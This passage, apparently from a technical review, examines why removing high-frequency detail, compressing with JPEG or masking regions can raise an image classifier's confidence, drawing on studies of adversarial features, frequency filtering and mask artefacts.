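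A second kind consists of patterns that matched the labels only in the training set. A network that has memorised these patterns will respond to them in new images, where they predict nothing. They can occur at any frequency, so a low-pass filter would remove only some of them. Wang and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and another with the labels shuffled, so that the second could only memorise. The network with true labels learned coarse content before fine content, while the one with shuffled labels learned both without favouring either.

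A network can also respond to patterns that never predicted anything, because of how its weights turned out. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) study such quirks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They train more copies of a network from different random starting points and check whether an adversarial image changes the copies' outputs too. If it doesn't, the alteration probably exploited a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug. These alterations were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial images from CIFAR-10 kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Images made specifically not to transfer to other copies kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to their original label. Shifting a masked image by a few pixels would also be an easy way to check a rise in confidence. If the rise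 disappears, it probably came from a quirk.

The third kind only looks like noise. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the class. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to average zero over the dataset. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

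average of y × f(x) > 0

that is, if it tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the most damaging change allowed to each image, such as shifting every pixel by a tiny amount. Otherwise it is non-robust.

To show that useful non-robust features exist, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and pick another class at random, such as "ship".
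2. Alter the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classifies the image as a ship.
3. Label the altered image "ship", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.

The visible content no longer matches the labels, so the new network can learn only from the slight alterations. It still classified unaltered test images well, so the alterations must contain patterns that predict the class in real photographs generally, not just in one training set. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the result, including in a harder version that always relabels each class as the next one on the list, so that the visible content consistently points to the wrong label. Their work on bugs qualifies the theory by showing that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature, but it does not undermine the evidence that useful non-robust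 features exist.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as "noise-like and meaningless to humans", so mistaking them for noise is understandable. They overlap with high-frequency content but are not the same thing, since Ilyas and colleagues define them without reference to frequency. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may fail to recognise them because they are "high-frequency features" spread across the whole image. It also points out that networks trained without them became less accurate on natural images, an effect that removing noise should not have.

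Some high-frequency content predicts the class. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) describes a CIFAR-10 network trained on images that kept only a 16 × 16 block of low-frequency coefficients out of 32 × 32. The network stopped responding to high frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images fell by only about 3%. This suggests that the high frequencies had helped, but that most of the information needed to classify the images was in the low frequencies.

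The fourth kind is rival evidence, which includes several of the best-known examples of "noise". Yang and colleagues describe the tiny spots on a frog as "interference information" that compression removed. The spots had made the frog resemble a spotted salamander, and they are good evidence for that class. In a similar case from Liu and colleagues, a vision transformer mistook a photograph of a kite (the bird of prey) for a bustard. When they deleted the 15 Fourier coefficients that scored highest for the wrong answer, the network switched to "kite". Turned back into a picture, the deleted coefficients resembled a yellow background, which is common in the dataset's photographs of bustards, whereas most of its kites appear against blue sky. The yellow background misled the network on this photograph, but it carries information about the class. It is also a broad area of colour rather than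 fine detail.

Only sensor grain, compression artefacts and patterns that predict nothing outside the training set are noise in the strict sense. Removing the other two kinds can still raise confidence, but it does so because the network loses information that happened to be evidence against its answer.

### A worked example with two signals

The following example shows why counting how often confidence rises cannot distinguish useful content from noise that a network weights too heavily. It is not a model of any real network.

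Suppose images belong to class A or B, and each contains a low-frequency signal and a high-frequency signal. In class A, the two signals are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The low-frequency signal has mean 2, and the high-frequency signal, which is much less informative, has mean 0.5. Class B is the same except that the means are −2 and −0.5. The network multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results, then classifies the image as A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative. Ilyas and colleagues use the same kind of classifier in their theory. Removing the high-frequency signal sets it to 0, halfway between its means for the two classes.

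Because the classes mirror each other, it is enough to follow images of class A. Accuracy is then the probability that the weighted sum is positive, which depends only on its mean divided by its standard deviation:

1. With the low signal alone, the ratio is 2 / 1 = 2, and accuracy is 97.7%.
2. The best weights are proportional to the means, so 2 for the low signal and 0.5 for the high one. The sum has mean 4.25 and standard deviation √4.25 = 2.06. The ratio is 2.06, and accuracy is 98.0%.
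3. With equal weights of 1, the sum has mean 2.5 and standard deviation √2 = 1.41. The ratio falls to 1.77, and accuracy to 96.1%.

Removing the high signal from every image therefore lowers the first network's accuracy from 98.0% to 97.7% but raises the second's from 96.1% to 97.7%. The second network weights the high signal so heavily that the signal's random variation causes more errors than its information prevents.

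Removing the high signal raises confidence in the correct class equally often for both networks, because confidence rises whenever the signal was negative, whatever its positive weight. The signal is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and variance 1, so it is negative on 31% of images. The table adds a third case, in which the high signal is pure noise with mean 0.

| High signal | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, high signal removed | Confidence in correct class rises | Confidence in predicted class rises |
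|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, best weights | 98.0% | 97.7% | 31% | 31% |
| Useful, equal weights | 96.1% | 97.7% | 31% | 28% |
| Pure noise, equal weights | 92.1% | 97.7% | 50% | 43% |

The explanation does slightly worse if we count rises in confidence in the predicted class, because the network that overweights its high-frequency signal then shows fewer rises than the one that uses it perfectly. An overweighted signal more often determines the prediction by itself, and a signal that determined the prediction can't have been evidence against it. Pure noise does produce more rises, but so would a weak useful signal. If the signal's mean were 0.1 instead of 0.5, confidence in the correct class would rise on 46% of images.

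The average change in the network's score also doesn't show whether accuracy improves. The high signal favours the correct class on average whenever its mean is 0.5, so removing it lowers the correct class's average score in both of the first two networks, even though accuracy improves in one of them.

In this example, removal improves accuracy only if the high signal's weight, relative to the low signal's, is more than about twice the best value. Training normally pushes the weights towards their best values, so the noise explanation also has to account for such a large error. Memorised patterns could cause it. If the high signal had a mean of 2 in the training images, equal weights would be best for those images but would give the high signal too much weight on new images, where its mean is only 0.5.

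### Accuracy under blanket removal as a test

The example suggests that a better test than counting rises in confidence is to remove the same kind of content from every image, without consulting the network's output, and measure the change in accuracy. Accuracy should rise if the content is overweighted noise. It should fall if the network uses the content well, though confidence will still rise on a sizeable minority of images. Wang and colleagues saw this mixed pattern in an object detector. Low-pass filtering lowered its overall score, but it recognised some objects better in 1,684 of 5,000 images.

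In a real network, a fall in accuracy after filtering is weak evidence that the removed content was useful, unless a network trained on filtered images shows the same fall. Filtered photographs differ from the training images, and that difference can lower accuracy even if the filter removed only noise. A rise is stronger evidence that the removed content was harmful, because removing it must have improved accuracy by more than the unfamiliar images reduced it.

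## What happens when only high frequencies are removed

Ordinary classifiers usually become less accurate when researchers remove the high frequencies from every photograph in a test set. This could happen just because filtered images differ from the ones the classifiers were trained on. Training networks on fine detail alone and filtering each photograph to a different degree give better evidence about whether the detail was noise.

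### Learning from coarse or fine detail alone

Wang and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts at a cut-off radius and trained separate ResNet-18 networks on each part. They then tested every network on unfiltered images, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Cut-off radius | Share of coefficients in the low part | Accuracy after training on the low part | Accuracy after training on the high part |
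|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 19% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 43% | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 78% | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The ordinary network, trained on unfiltered images, scored 85.6%, and 5% of the coefficients were enough for 61.7%. Coarse content alone is therefore enough to reach much of the ordinary network's score.

Except at the smallest radius, the networks trained on fine detail did little or no better than guessing on unfiltered test images. This seems to support calling that detail noise, but the networks classified 94% to 99% of their training images correctly, so they had learned something. They may have memorised patterns peculiar to those images, or they may have learned patterns that do predict the class. In the second case, the coarse shapes and colours of the test images could have outweighed those patterns, because the networks had never been trained on anything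 coarse.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) avoided this mismatch by filtering the training and test images in the same way. With severe high-pass filtering, ImageNet networks still classified more than 50% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. People can see almost nothing in these images without boosted contrast. With severe low-pass filtering, which left little more than blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%. The two cut-offs aren't equivalent, so these figures can't establish whether fine detail matters more than coarse. But the high-pass result shows that high-frequency content as a whole carries a lot of dependable information about the class, so the noise explanation can apply to only some of that content.

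The singular-value test suggests that the useful part of the high frequencies is not ordinary grain that happens to differ between classes. The test splits an image into layers, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row and scaling the result by a weight, the singular value. The few layers with the largest weights hold the main shapes and shading, while random grain spreads across all the layers, so the weak layers, those with small weights, hold mostly grain and faint detail. Wang and colleagues found far fewer images whose classification depended on the weak layers than on the high frequencies.

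However, Wang and colleagues give no counts. The weak layers also contain some real texture, so the split doesn't isolate grain cleanly. The test also doesn't rule out patterns that the network memorised in training, which are noise on a new image even though they aren't random.

### Filtering images for a network that is already trained

When removing parts of an image raises a network's confidence, the network's weights are fixed, so the relevant evidence is how filtering affects a network that isn't retrained. Wang and colleagues trained RetinaNet, an object detector, on unfiltered photographs from the COCO dataset and then tested it on filtered ones. Its mean average precision, a standard score that rises with correct detections and falls with false ones, dropped from 35.6% to 27.5% on low-pass images and to 10.7% on high-pass images.

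The detector still recognised some objects better in 34% of the low-pass images. This share can make improvements seem more common than they are, because a photograph counts if any one of its objects scores better. If each object had an independent 10% chance of scoring better, about 34% of photographs with four objects would count. Wang and colleagues inspected examples and found no apparent reason for the improvements.

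They also tried smoothing the network instead of the image. A convolutional network's first layer slides small grids of weights across the picture, and mixing each weight with its neighbours makes the layer respond less to fine detail. The mildest smoothing lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 81.5%, and the strongest lowered it to 63.1%. The photographs are unchanged, but the later layers still receive unusual inputs, so part of the drop may have a cause other than the loss of useful detail.

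Instead of removing high frequencies, Yin and colleagues added stripe patterns to the test images, one at a time and always at the same strength, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. This is good evidence for the first premise of the noise explanation, that the output depends on high-frequency content, but weak evidence for the second. Fine stripes are naturally much weaker than coarse ones in photographs, so adding a fine stripe of fixed strength changes a normal image far more. It can cause many errors even in a network that makes good use of the fine detail already in the image.

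Low-pass filtering helps when a photograph contains a lot of added noise, as the noise explanation requires, at least for networks trained with the filter. Yin and colleagues trained networks with a low-pass filter in front. These did better than ordinary networks on images with random noise or blur, but worse on images with fog or altered contrast, which are mainly low-frequency changes. A typical test photograph, though, probably contains little noise to remove. As Yang and colleagues note, most ImageNet photographs are JPEGs with quality settings between 91 and 100, so they should contain few compression artefacts.

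### Misleading content at low frequencies

A classifier can also pick up misleading patterns from the coarse end of the spectrum. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that a network relies on to recognise a particular class. They used ten ImageNet classes and repeated this procedure for each class:

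1. Remove one frequency from all the test images of the class, and record how much the network's loss (its measure of error) goes up.
2. Repeat for every frequency, and rank them by the increase.
3. Keep only the top 5% of frequencies in every test image, including images of the other nine classes.
4. Count how often the network still recognises the class, and how often it assigns images of other classes to it.

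A ResNet-18 recognised 80% of zebras when only the zebra frequencies were left, but it also labelled 12% of other images as zebras. A VGG-16 given only the container-ship frequencies recognised 70% of the ships, but it labelled 42% of other images as ships, up from 1.3% before filtering. Removing most of an image's frequencies can therefore make a network predict a class for which the image contains no real evidence.

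These shortcuts can involve high or low frequencies. Zebra photographs have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, whereas hummingbird photographs have less energy than the other classes across almost the whole spectrum. When Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues trained networks on artificial images with controlled frequencies, the networks first learned the class with the most distinctive band, even when that was the highest band. The hummingbird case suggests another way for confidence to rise. If a network uses smoothness as a sign of a hummingbird, blurring a photograph could raise its confidence in "hummingbird" without removing anything misleading.

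Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* that low-frequency content can lower a classifier's accuracy. They studied images in which texture matters more than shape, such as tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces. They removed increasing amounts of the low, middle or high frequencies from both the training and test images, and trained a network from scratch each time. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10%, while removing high frequencies made little difference.

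Şirin and colleagues describe the low frequencies as background features such as shading and camera effects. Networks rely on them because they are easy to learn, even though the finer detail predicts the class better. Removing low frequencies raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3%. On some of the texture tasks, adding artificial fog, a low-frequency change, cut accuracy by as much as 70%, and removing low frequencies recovered up to 40%. Because every network was retrained, these results don't show how a fixed network's confidence would respond. But they do undermine the inference that content was high-frequency because it was misleading.

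### How JPEG discards detail

The most striking rise after the removal of fine detail comes from JPEG compression, the brambling photograph of Yang and colleagues. JPEG treats brightness and colour separately, and rounds the 64 pattern coefficients of every 8 × 8 block. Salamah, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning*, write this rounding, called quantisation, as replacing each coefficient z with

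round(z / q) × q

where q is the step size for that pattern. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 40. With a step of 100, it becomes 0, as does every coefficient smaller than 50. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

An ideal low-pass filter removes fine patterns however strong they are, whereas JPEG removes the weak ones and keeps the strong ones. The crisp outline of a bird can therefore survive while the faint texture of a hedge behind it disappears. JPEG's rounding can also strengthen a pattern. For example, with a step of 100, a coefficient of 60 becomes 100. Because JPEG rounds each block separately, neighbouring blocks may no longer match at their shared edge, which adds fine detail that wasn't in the original.

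Yang and colleagues use the first of these effects to explain the brambling's rise from 37% to 72%. They think quantisation probably took more energy from the background than from the bird. The network's next operation, which sets negative values to zero, then removed nearly all of the remaining background.

But compression may instead have removed markings on the bird that resemble those of a junco, the network's original answer. Compressing only the background, and then only the bird, would help distinguish the two explanations. The second example, the spotted frog, is much weaker because compression only moved the correct class from sixth place to fifth, and the network still got the answer wrong.

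### One setting, the best setting or all of them

Two selected photographs can't show how often compression helps, so Yang and colleagues compressed each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at ten quality settings, from 100 down to 10 in steps of 10. They used the 11 versions of each image, including the original, in three ways with two networks.

| Procedure | Uses the true label? | Inception V3 accuracy | ResNet-50 V2 accuracy |
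|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | No | 77.6% | 75.6% |
| One quality setting for every image | No | Falls as quality falls | Falls as quality falls |
| Best of 11 versions for each image | Yes | 83.4% | 81.0% |
| All 11 versions fed to one larger network | No | 78.0% | 76.0% |

Compressing every image at the same setting lowered accuracy. This is weak evidence against the idea that the discarded detail is mostly noise that the networks overweight. Neither network had trained on these compressed copies, so their unfamiliarity could also have lowered accuracy.

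The best-of-11 procedure, which Yang and colleagues call the Highest Rank Selector, raised accuracy by about 5.6 points on average. It runs the network on all 11 versions of an image and picks the one where the true label ranks highest. This cannot lower accuracy, because the original image is one of the 11. If the network classified the original correctly, the true label already ranks first there, so the selector has at least one correct version to choose. Yang and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing among the 11 versions can be more accurate.

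The guarantee holds whatever the alterations do to the image. Because the true label guides the choice, the selection effect would produce a gain even if compression changed the scores at random. Inception V3 misclassified 22.4% of the originals, and the selector corrected about a quarter of those. If the ten copies were independent attempts, each would need to correct only about 3% of the misclassified images to produce that result. In practice, the copies tend to succeed or fail on the same images, so the true rate per copy must be higher, though it could still be low.

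A fair control would give the selector ten other versions of the image that are changed about as much but keep their fine detail, such as copies with small shifts or changes in brightness. If these produced a similar gain, there would be no reason to attribute the original gain to the loss of high frequencies in particular.

The selector chose quality 10 more often than any other setting, but its rule breaks ties in favour of the lowest quality. Whenever the network classifies every version correctly, the selector picks quality 10, even though the network would also have been right with the original. The frequency of this choice therefore doesn't show that heavy compression is especially helpful.

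The 11-version network is the most realistic of the three tests because it classifies images without being given the correct label. Yang and colleagues ran all 11 versions of each image through identical copies of the original network, joined the outputs and trained a new final layer to combine them, then retrained some of the earlier layers. If compressed copies often revealed what noise had hidden, the combined network could learn to use them. It gained about 0.4 points, a fourteenth of what the label-guided selector gained.

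Training only the new final layer added 0.2 points for Inception V3 and 0.3 for ResNet-50 V2. Even these small gains may not come from removing noise, because combining predictions from several versions of an image often helps whatever the versions are. But Yang and colleagues didn't have enough graphics memory to train the whole network, and they expect that fuller training might increase the gain.

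They report another selector that works without the true label. It picks the most heavily compressed version that leaves the network's top answer unchanged. The average file shrank to about a ninth of its size, so for most photographs the answer didn't depend on the discarded detail. Top-1 accuracy stays the same because the selector keeps the top answer, but the share of images with the true class among the top five answers fell from 93.8% to 92.5% for Inception V3, and from 92.8% to 91.3% for ResNet-50 V2.

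That fall can only have come from images the network had misclassified, since a correct top answer is always in the top five. On those images, the true class dropped out of the top five more often than it entered. If compression mainly removed noise, the true class should have tended to rise in the ranking. However, the selector is biased against such rises, because it rejects any compressed version that corrects the network's answer.

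### Training with compression

If JPEG removed noise that networks otherwise have to learn to ignore, training on compressed photographs should be easier. *Deep layers beware* (2023) reports no sign of this. Compression to as little as 14% of the original size left accuracy about the same, but networks didn't learn faster, smaller networks didn't catch up with larger ones, and the trained networks were no more resistant to noise in the input.

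Salamah and colleagues, including Yang, got better results by putting a JPEG layer in front of a network and training the two together. The layer has 128 adjustable step sizes, 64 for brightness and 64 for colour. They attribute the earlier gains to compression's ability to "remove noise and disturbing background features".

Ordinary rounding blocks this kind of training, because a tiny change in the step size usually leaves the rounded value of z / q unchanged, so training gets almost no useful signal. Salamah and colleagues replace rounding with a weighted average of all the values a coefficient could be rounded to, where the value i × q has a weight proportional to

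exp(−α(z − i × q)²)

The nearest values count most. As α grows, the average approaches ordinary rounding.

Accuracy improved on every dataset. On ImageNet the gain was 0.2 to 0.4 points for three networks, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.7 to 1.6 points for seven. On four collections of similar-looking birds, dogs, flowers and pets, it ranged from 1.9 to 20.9 points. The largest gain was on flowers, where a DenseNet-121 went from 51.3% to 72.2%.

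Such collections typically have few training images per class, so a network can more easily memorise fine detail that doesn't recur in new images. The learned compression may have discarded some of that detail, which would be noise in the strict sense. But the soft rounding also adds a non-linear operation, which Salamah and colleagues say makes the network more expressive. Their evidence for a cleaner background is again a visual comparison of outputs from the early layers, along with heat maps that focus more closely on the bird.

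They measured accuracy rather than confidence, and their networks had adapted to compression. They cite earlier work in which optimised JPEG tables improved the performance of networks with fixed weights, but only slightly. This is still the best evidence here that blanket removal can help a fixed network, provided the quantisation steps are tuned to that network.

JPEG compression tuned for neural networks can keep more fine detail than default JPEG. *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) compares the two at the same file size. In its sample ImageNet pictures, the tuned version keeps more of the high-frequency edges or gives the object better contrast with its background. MobileNetV2, a small classifier, labels the tuned versions correctly and the default versions incorrectly. The examples are selected, but they suggest that an object's sharp edges should be among the last things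 a compressor discards.

### Filtering out an attack

High-frequency content can mislead a network when someone has added it for that purpose. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary images with adversarial ones by low-pass filtering both and gradually restoring the higher frequencies.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose to its normal level as finer detail was restored. On adversarial images, the accuracy of convolutional networks rose to around 40%, then fell to 0% as the fine detail restored the attack. Chen and colleagues found the same rise and fall on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and with four attack methods. Vision transformers' accuracy on adversarial images started to fall at lower frequencies, so even in those images the misleading content wasn't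 confined to fine detail.

The adversarial curve fits the noise explanation, but the ordinary curve is evidence against it, because filtering improved accuracy only on the attacked images. Even on those images, filtering usually wouldn't produce the rise in confidence at issue here, which is in the class predicted on the intact image. For an adversarial image, that is the attacker's class, so when filtering weakens the attack, confidence in it should fall and confidence in the true class should rise.

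Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they smoothed their network's weights. The strongest smoothing raised accuracy against a simple attack from 10.7% to 17.1%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 22 percentage points.

### Mistakes more like people's

A filter can also change which mistakes a network makes. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred test images for a large vision transformer without retraining it. The images came from a benchmark of 17 experiments that includes distorted photographs, sketches and silhouettes. People had answered the same questions after seeing each image for 200 milliseconds.

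| Measure | Network, original images | Network, blurred images | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Error consistency with people | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Shape bias | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Shape bias is measured with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. It is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Blur removes much of the texture, so the increase in shape bias is unsurprising.

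Error consistency measures whether the network and a person are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If c is the observed share of images on which they are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance, the score is

(c − e) / (1 − e)

If the average figures applied to a single set of images, the network and the person would both be right or both be wrong on roughly 73% of images before the blur and 75% after it.

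Removing only high frequencies made the network agree more with people, but its accuracy fell by 6 points. Wolff and colleagues say the fall is to be expected because blur removes "features that the model can use". They did not measure confidence. When they had a program search for the filter that maximised agreement with people, it found a low-pass filter. That result is not evidence that the filter removed noise, because agreement here partly means failing on the same images as people, and a filter could increase it by removing information that only the network had been using.

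### What happens to confidence

Accuracy changes only when the network's answer changes, so it does not show a rise in confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 in the same answer. Researchers generally expect blur to lower confidence. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (2025) bases its experiment with blurred images on the assumption that blur makes features less informative and moves the probabilities towards an even split, but does not report this as a finding. The shrinking margins in *Same Answer, Different Representations* fit that expectation, but come only from sample images.

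Confidence that a model states in words is different from a classifier's confidence. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested versions of GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude that are now old. The models answered questions about pictures with added noise, blur or JPEG compression, and gave a confidence score with each answer. Most scores were high whether the answers were right or wrong, so a high score on a degraded picture needn't mean that the degradation helped.

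The most direct measurements come from Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding*. To test whether filtering could reveal which images a network had trained on, they applied increasingly strong low-pass filters to 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 1,000 new ones. At each step, they recorded a ResNet-18's confidence in the class it had predicted on the intact image.

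Average confidence fell as the filters removed more detail, but images responded very differently. Calculated from the reported figures, the spread of confidence across images grew from about 0.11 on intact images to about 0.41 after the third filter. If this spread is a standard deviation, its maximum for values between 0 and 1 is 0.5, reached only when half the values are 0 and half are 1. A spread of 0.41 would therefore mean that the classifier lost nearly all its confidence on many images but kept most of it on many others.

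Confidence could have risen on some images even though the average fell. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki report averages and spreads, but not the share of images on which confidence rose. Their network classified 92% of test images correctly, so its confidence probably started close to 1 on most of them and had little room to increase. Repeating the measurement on ImageNet, where predictions are often less certain, would be a better test.

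Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki also trained a second network on only 5,000 images until it classified all of them correctly, but it classified only 54.9% of new images correctly. If it had memorised fine patterns that only confuse it on new images, removing the finest detail should have raised its confidence on those images, or at least lowered it less than on the training images. Instead, its confidence fell more on the new images. Part of the difference may arise because the network started out more confident on the training images, and the softmax makes high confidence harder to change. Even so, removing fine detail did not raise average confidence on new images, although the network was about as overfitted as a network can be.

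## What masking a region takes away and what it adds

Most of the removals that have raised confidence, including the one in the dog example, black out regions or pixels instead of filtering the image. The loss of high-frequency noise can explain such a rise only if the mask reduced the image's high-frequency content, but a sharp-edged mask can increase it.

### The spectrum of a masked image

Masking with a black fill multiplies the image by the mask, pixel by pixel. The mask is also a picture, so it too is a sum of stripe patterns, and multiplying two stripe patterns produces two new ones:

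cos(A) × cos(B) = ½ cos(A − B) + ½ cos(A + B)

If the image has a broad pattern with 3 stripes across its width and the mask has a finer one with 20, the masked image gains patterns with 17 and 23 stripes. The same happens for every pair of image and mask patterns. This way of combining the two spectra is called convolution.

Suppose a mask keeps the left half of a picture and blacks out the right half. The mask is the sum of its average value, ½, and patterns with 1, 3, 5 and so on stripes. The pattern with k stripes has an amplitude of 2/(πk), which shrinks slowly and is still 0.03 at 21 stripes. Masking a picture of a blank grey wall, which has no stripes, therefore adds a 21-stripe pattern with an amplitude of 3% of the wall's brightness.

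A mask also removes the fine detail inside the region it covers, so the total amount of fine detail in the image can rise or fall. The table shows this for single rows of eight pixels. The differences between neighbouring pixels roughly measure fine detail, and squaring them gives more weight to sudden jumps.

| Row | Pixel values | Neighbour differences | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 700 |
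| Ramp, right half black | 10, 20, 30, 40, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, −40, 0, 0, 0 | 1,900 |
| Ramp, right half filled with 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 300 |
| Strong texture | 20, 80, 20, 80, 20, 80, 20, 80 | 60, −60, 60, −60, 60, −60, 60 | 25,200 |
| Texture, right half black | 20, 80, 20, 80, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 60, −60, 60, −80, 0, 0, 0 | 17,200 |

Blacking out half of the ramp removes three small steps but turns a fourth into a drop of 40, so the sum nearly triples. A fill that matches the brightness at the border avoids the drop. In the textured row, even with a black fill, the mask removes more detail than it adds.

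In a full picture, masking removes more detail when the region is large and textured, and adds more when the border is long and the brightness changes sharply across it. The dog's mask covered most of the picture and was trained to favour compact patches, so it probably removed more fine detail than it added. But it also removed the background's colours and large shapes and added a sharp outline.

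### Dropping random pixels

Scattered masks have far more border than compact ones. Luo and colleagues, who found that a ResNet-50's gradients were largest with 60% to 80% of the pixels removed, decided separately for each pixel whether to keep it or set it to zero. If a share q of the pixels goes to zero in a uniform patch of brightness 100, the average squared difference between neighbours rises from 0 to

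2q(1 − q) × 100²

This is 4,200 when q is 0.7, close to its maximum of 5,000 when q is 0.5. The gradients were therefore largest on images full of artificial fine detail, so it is hard to attribute the result to a loss of high-frequency content.

Luo and colleagues call the size of the gradients "activation", and they infer that the network extracts more relevant features when some pixels are missing. The softmax offers a simpler explanation, because a probability responds much more strongly to its logit near 0.5 than near 1. If they took the gradients of the probability, dropping pixels could have increased them just by making a confident network less certain. The gradients would then shrink again as the confidence approached zero. They found this rise and fall, and saw the same pattern in other networks.

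Their comparison of two kinds of grain, dropped pixels and added random noise, also fits poorly with the noise explanation. They plotted the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer for images with each kind. The images with dropped pixels stayed close to natural images, while many of the noisy ones did not. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences, but heavy grain apparently doesn't always disrupt the network.

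### Masks that add edges and masks that don't

The edges that a mask adds can also act as evidence for a class. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) shows this with a photograph that a network confidently and correctly classifies as a tabby cat. Multiplying the photograph by a specially designed mask changes it in ways people can barely see, but the network no longer recognises the cat. A program that searches for masks that produce high confidence could exploit the same weakness. The paper recommends using blur as the fill, so that a mask can only blur the image selectively, and penalising rough masks, but says that artefacts may still occur.

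Kolek and colleagues give an example in which the mask creates evidence for the class. They optimised a pixel mask for a photograph of a barn without requiring the mask to be smooth, and the masked image contained an artificial barn made of edges that weren't in the photograph. They measure such artefacts with a hallucination score:

hallucination score = (edge pixels in the masked image that are not edge pixels in the original) / (edge pixels in the original)

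With a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet photographs, unconstrained pixel masks scored extremely high. Very smooth pixel masks, which fade out gradually, scored close to zero. Masks on shearlet or wavelet coefficients scored somewhat higher than the smooth masks but far lower than the unconstrained ones.

One measure that Kolek and colleagues use to rank explanations divides the share of the class probability that survives masking by the share of the image's information that remains. The unconstrained masks scored highest on this measure but also added the most edges, which is why Kolek and colleagues rule them out. High confidence on a small remnant of an image is therefore weak evidence that the missing part was harmful, unless the mask is smooth or someone has checked for new edges.

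They also prove that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create new edges in a continuous image, meaning one with unlimited resolution. The argument has three steps:

1. Where an image is smooth in some direction, the coefficients of finer and finer shearlets shrink towards zero faster than any power of their size. At an edge, they shrink more slowly.
2. A mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, so it cannot make any coefficient larger.
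3. Coefficients that shrank quickly before masking still do so afterwards, so a smooth place cannot become an edge.

A similar theorem covers wavelets. Both theorems assume that masked coefficients shrink towards zero, as they do in the final picture. But Kolek and colleagues replace the masked coefficients with random values while searching for the mask, and these can add detail. Real photographs also have limited resolution, which is why the measured scores are low rather than zero.

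Removing only the fine wavelet or shearlet coefficients from a region is therefore a much better test of the noise explanation than blacking the region out. Kolek and colleagues did not run that test, but they did start with the shearlet coefficients their method had kept and track the class probability as they added the rest, using 50 ImageNet images and three networks. The probability rose quickly to a peak and then collapsed. They attributed the collapse to the arbitrary order in which the coefficients were added. It need not mean that the added coefficients were harmful, since an image missing an arbitrary half of its coefficients looks unlike any photograph.

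### Pixels that lower confidence when they return

Even a mask that adds no edges leaves open whether the lost content was noise or rival evidence. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, provide a way to examine this by dividing an image's pixels according to what they do for the prediction:

- Sufficient pixels are a minimal set that gives the original class when everything else is masked.
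- Necessary pixels are a minimal set whose removal from the full image changes the class.
- Complete pixels are a minimal set that passes both tests. The set can also have to reach a chosen share of the original confidence.
- Adjustment pixels are those that must be added to the complete set to bring the confidence back to exactly its original value.

Finding the smallest sets is too slow, so their program approximates them. It ranks the pixels by their estimated influence on the class, then adds them one by one to a blank image, with masked pixels set to 0, while removing them from a copy of the original. It stops when the classifier assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the copy. If the classifier's confidence in the first image is now higher than in the original, the program adds the lowest-ranked pixels until the two confidences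 match to four decimal places.

A ResNet-50 classifies one of their photographs as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient pixels alone score only 0.04, but the complete pixels score 0.757. When the complete pixels are masked out, the network classifies the rest of the picture as a toilet seat. The rise in the washbasin's probability seems to come from removing evidence for a similar, competing class, since the softmax divides a fixed total among the classes.

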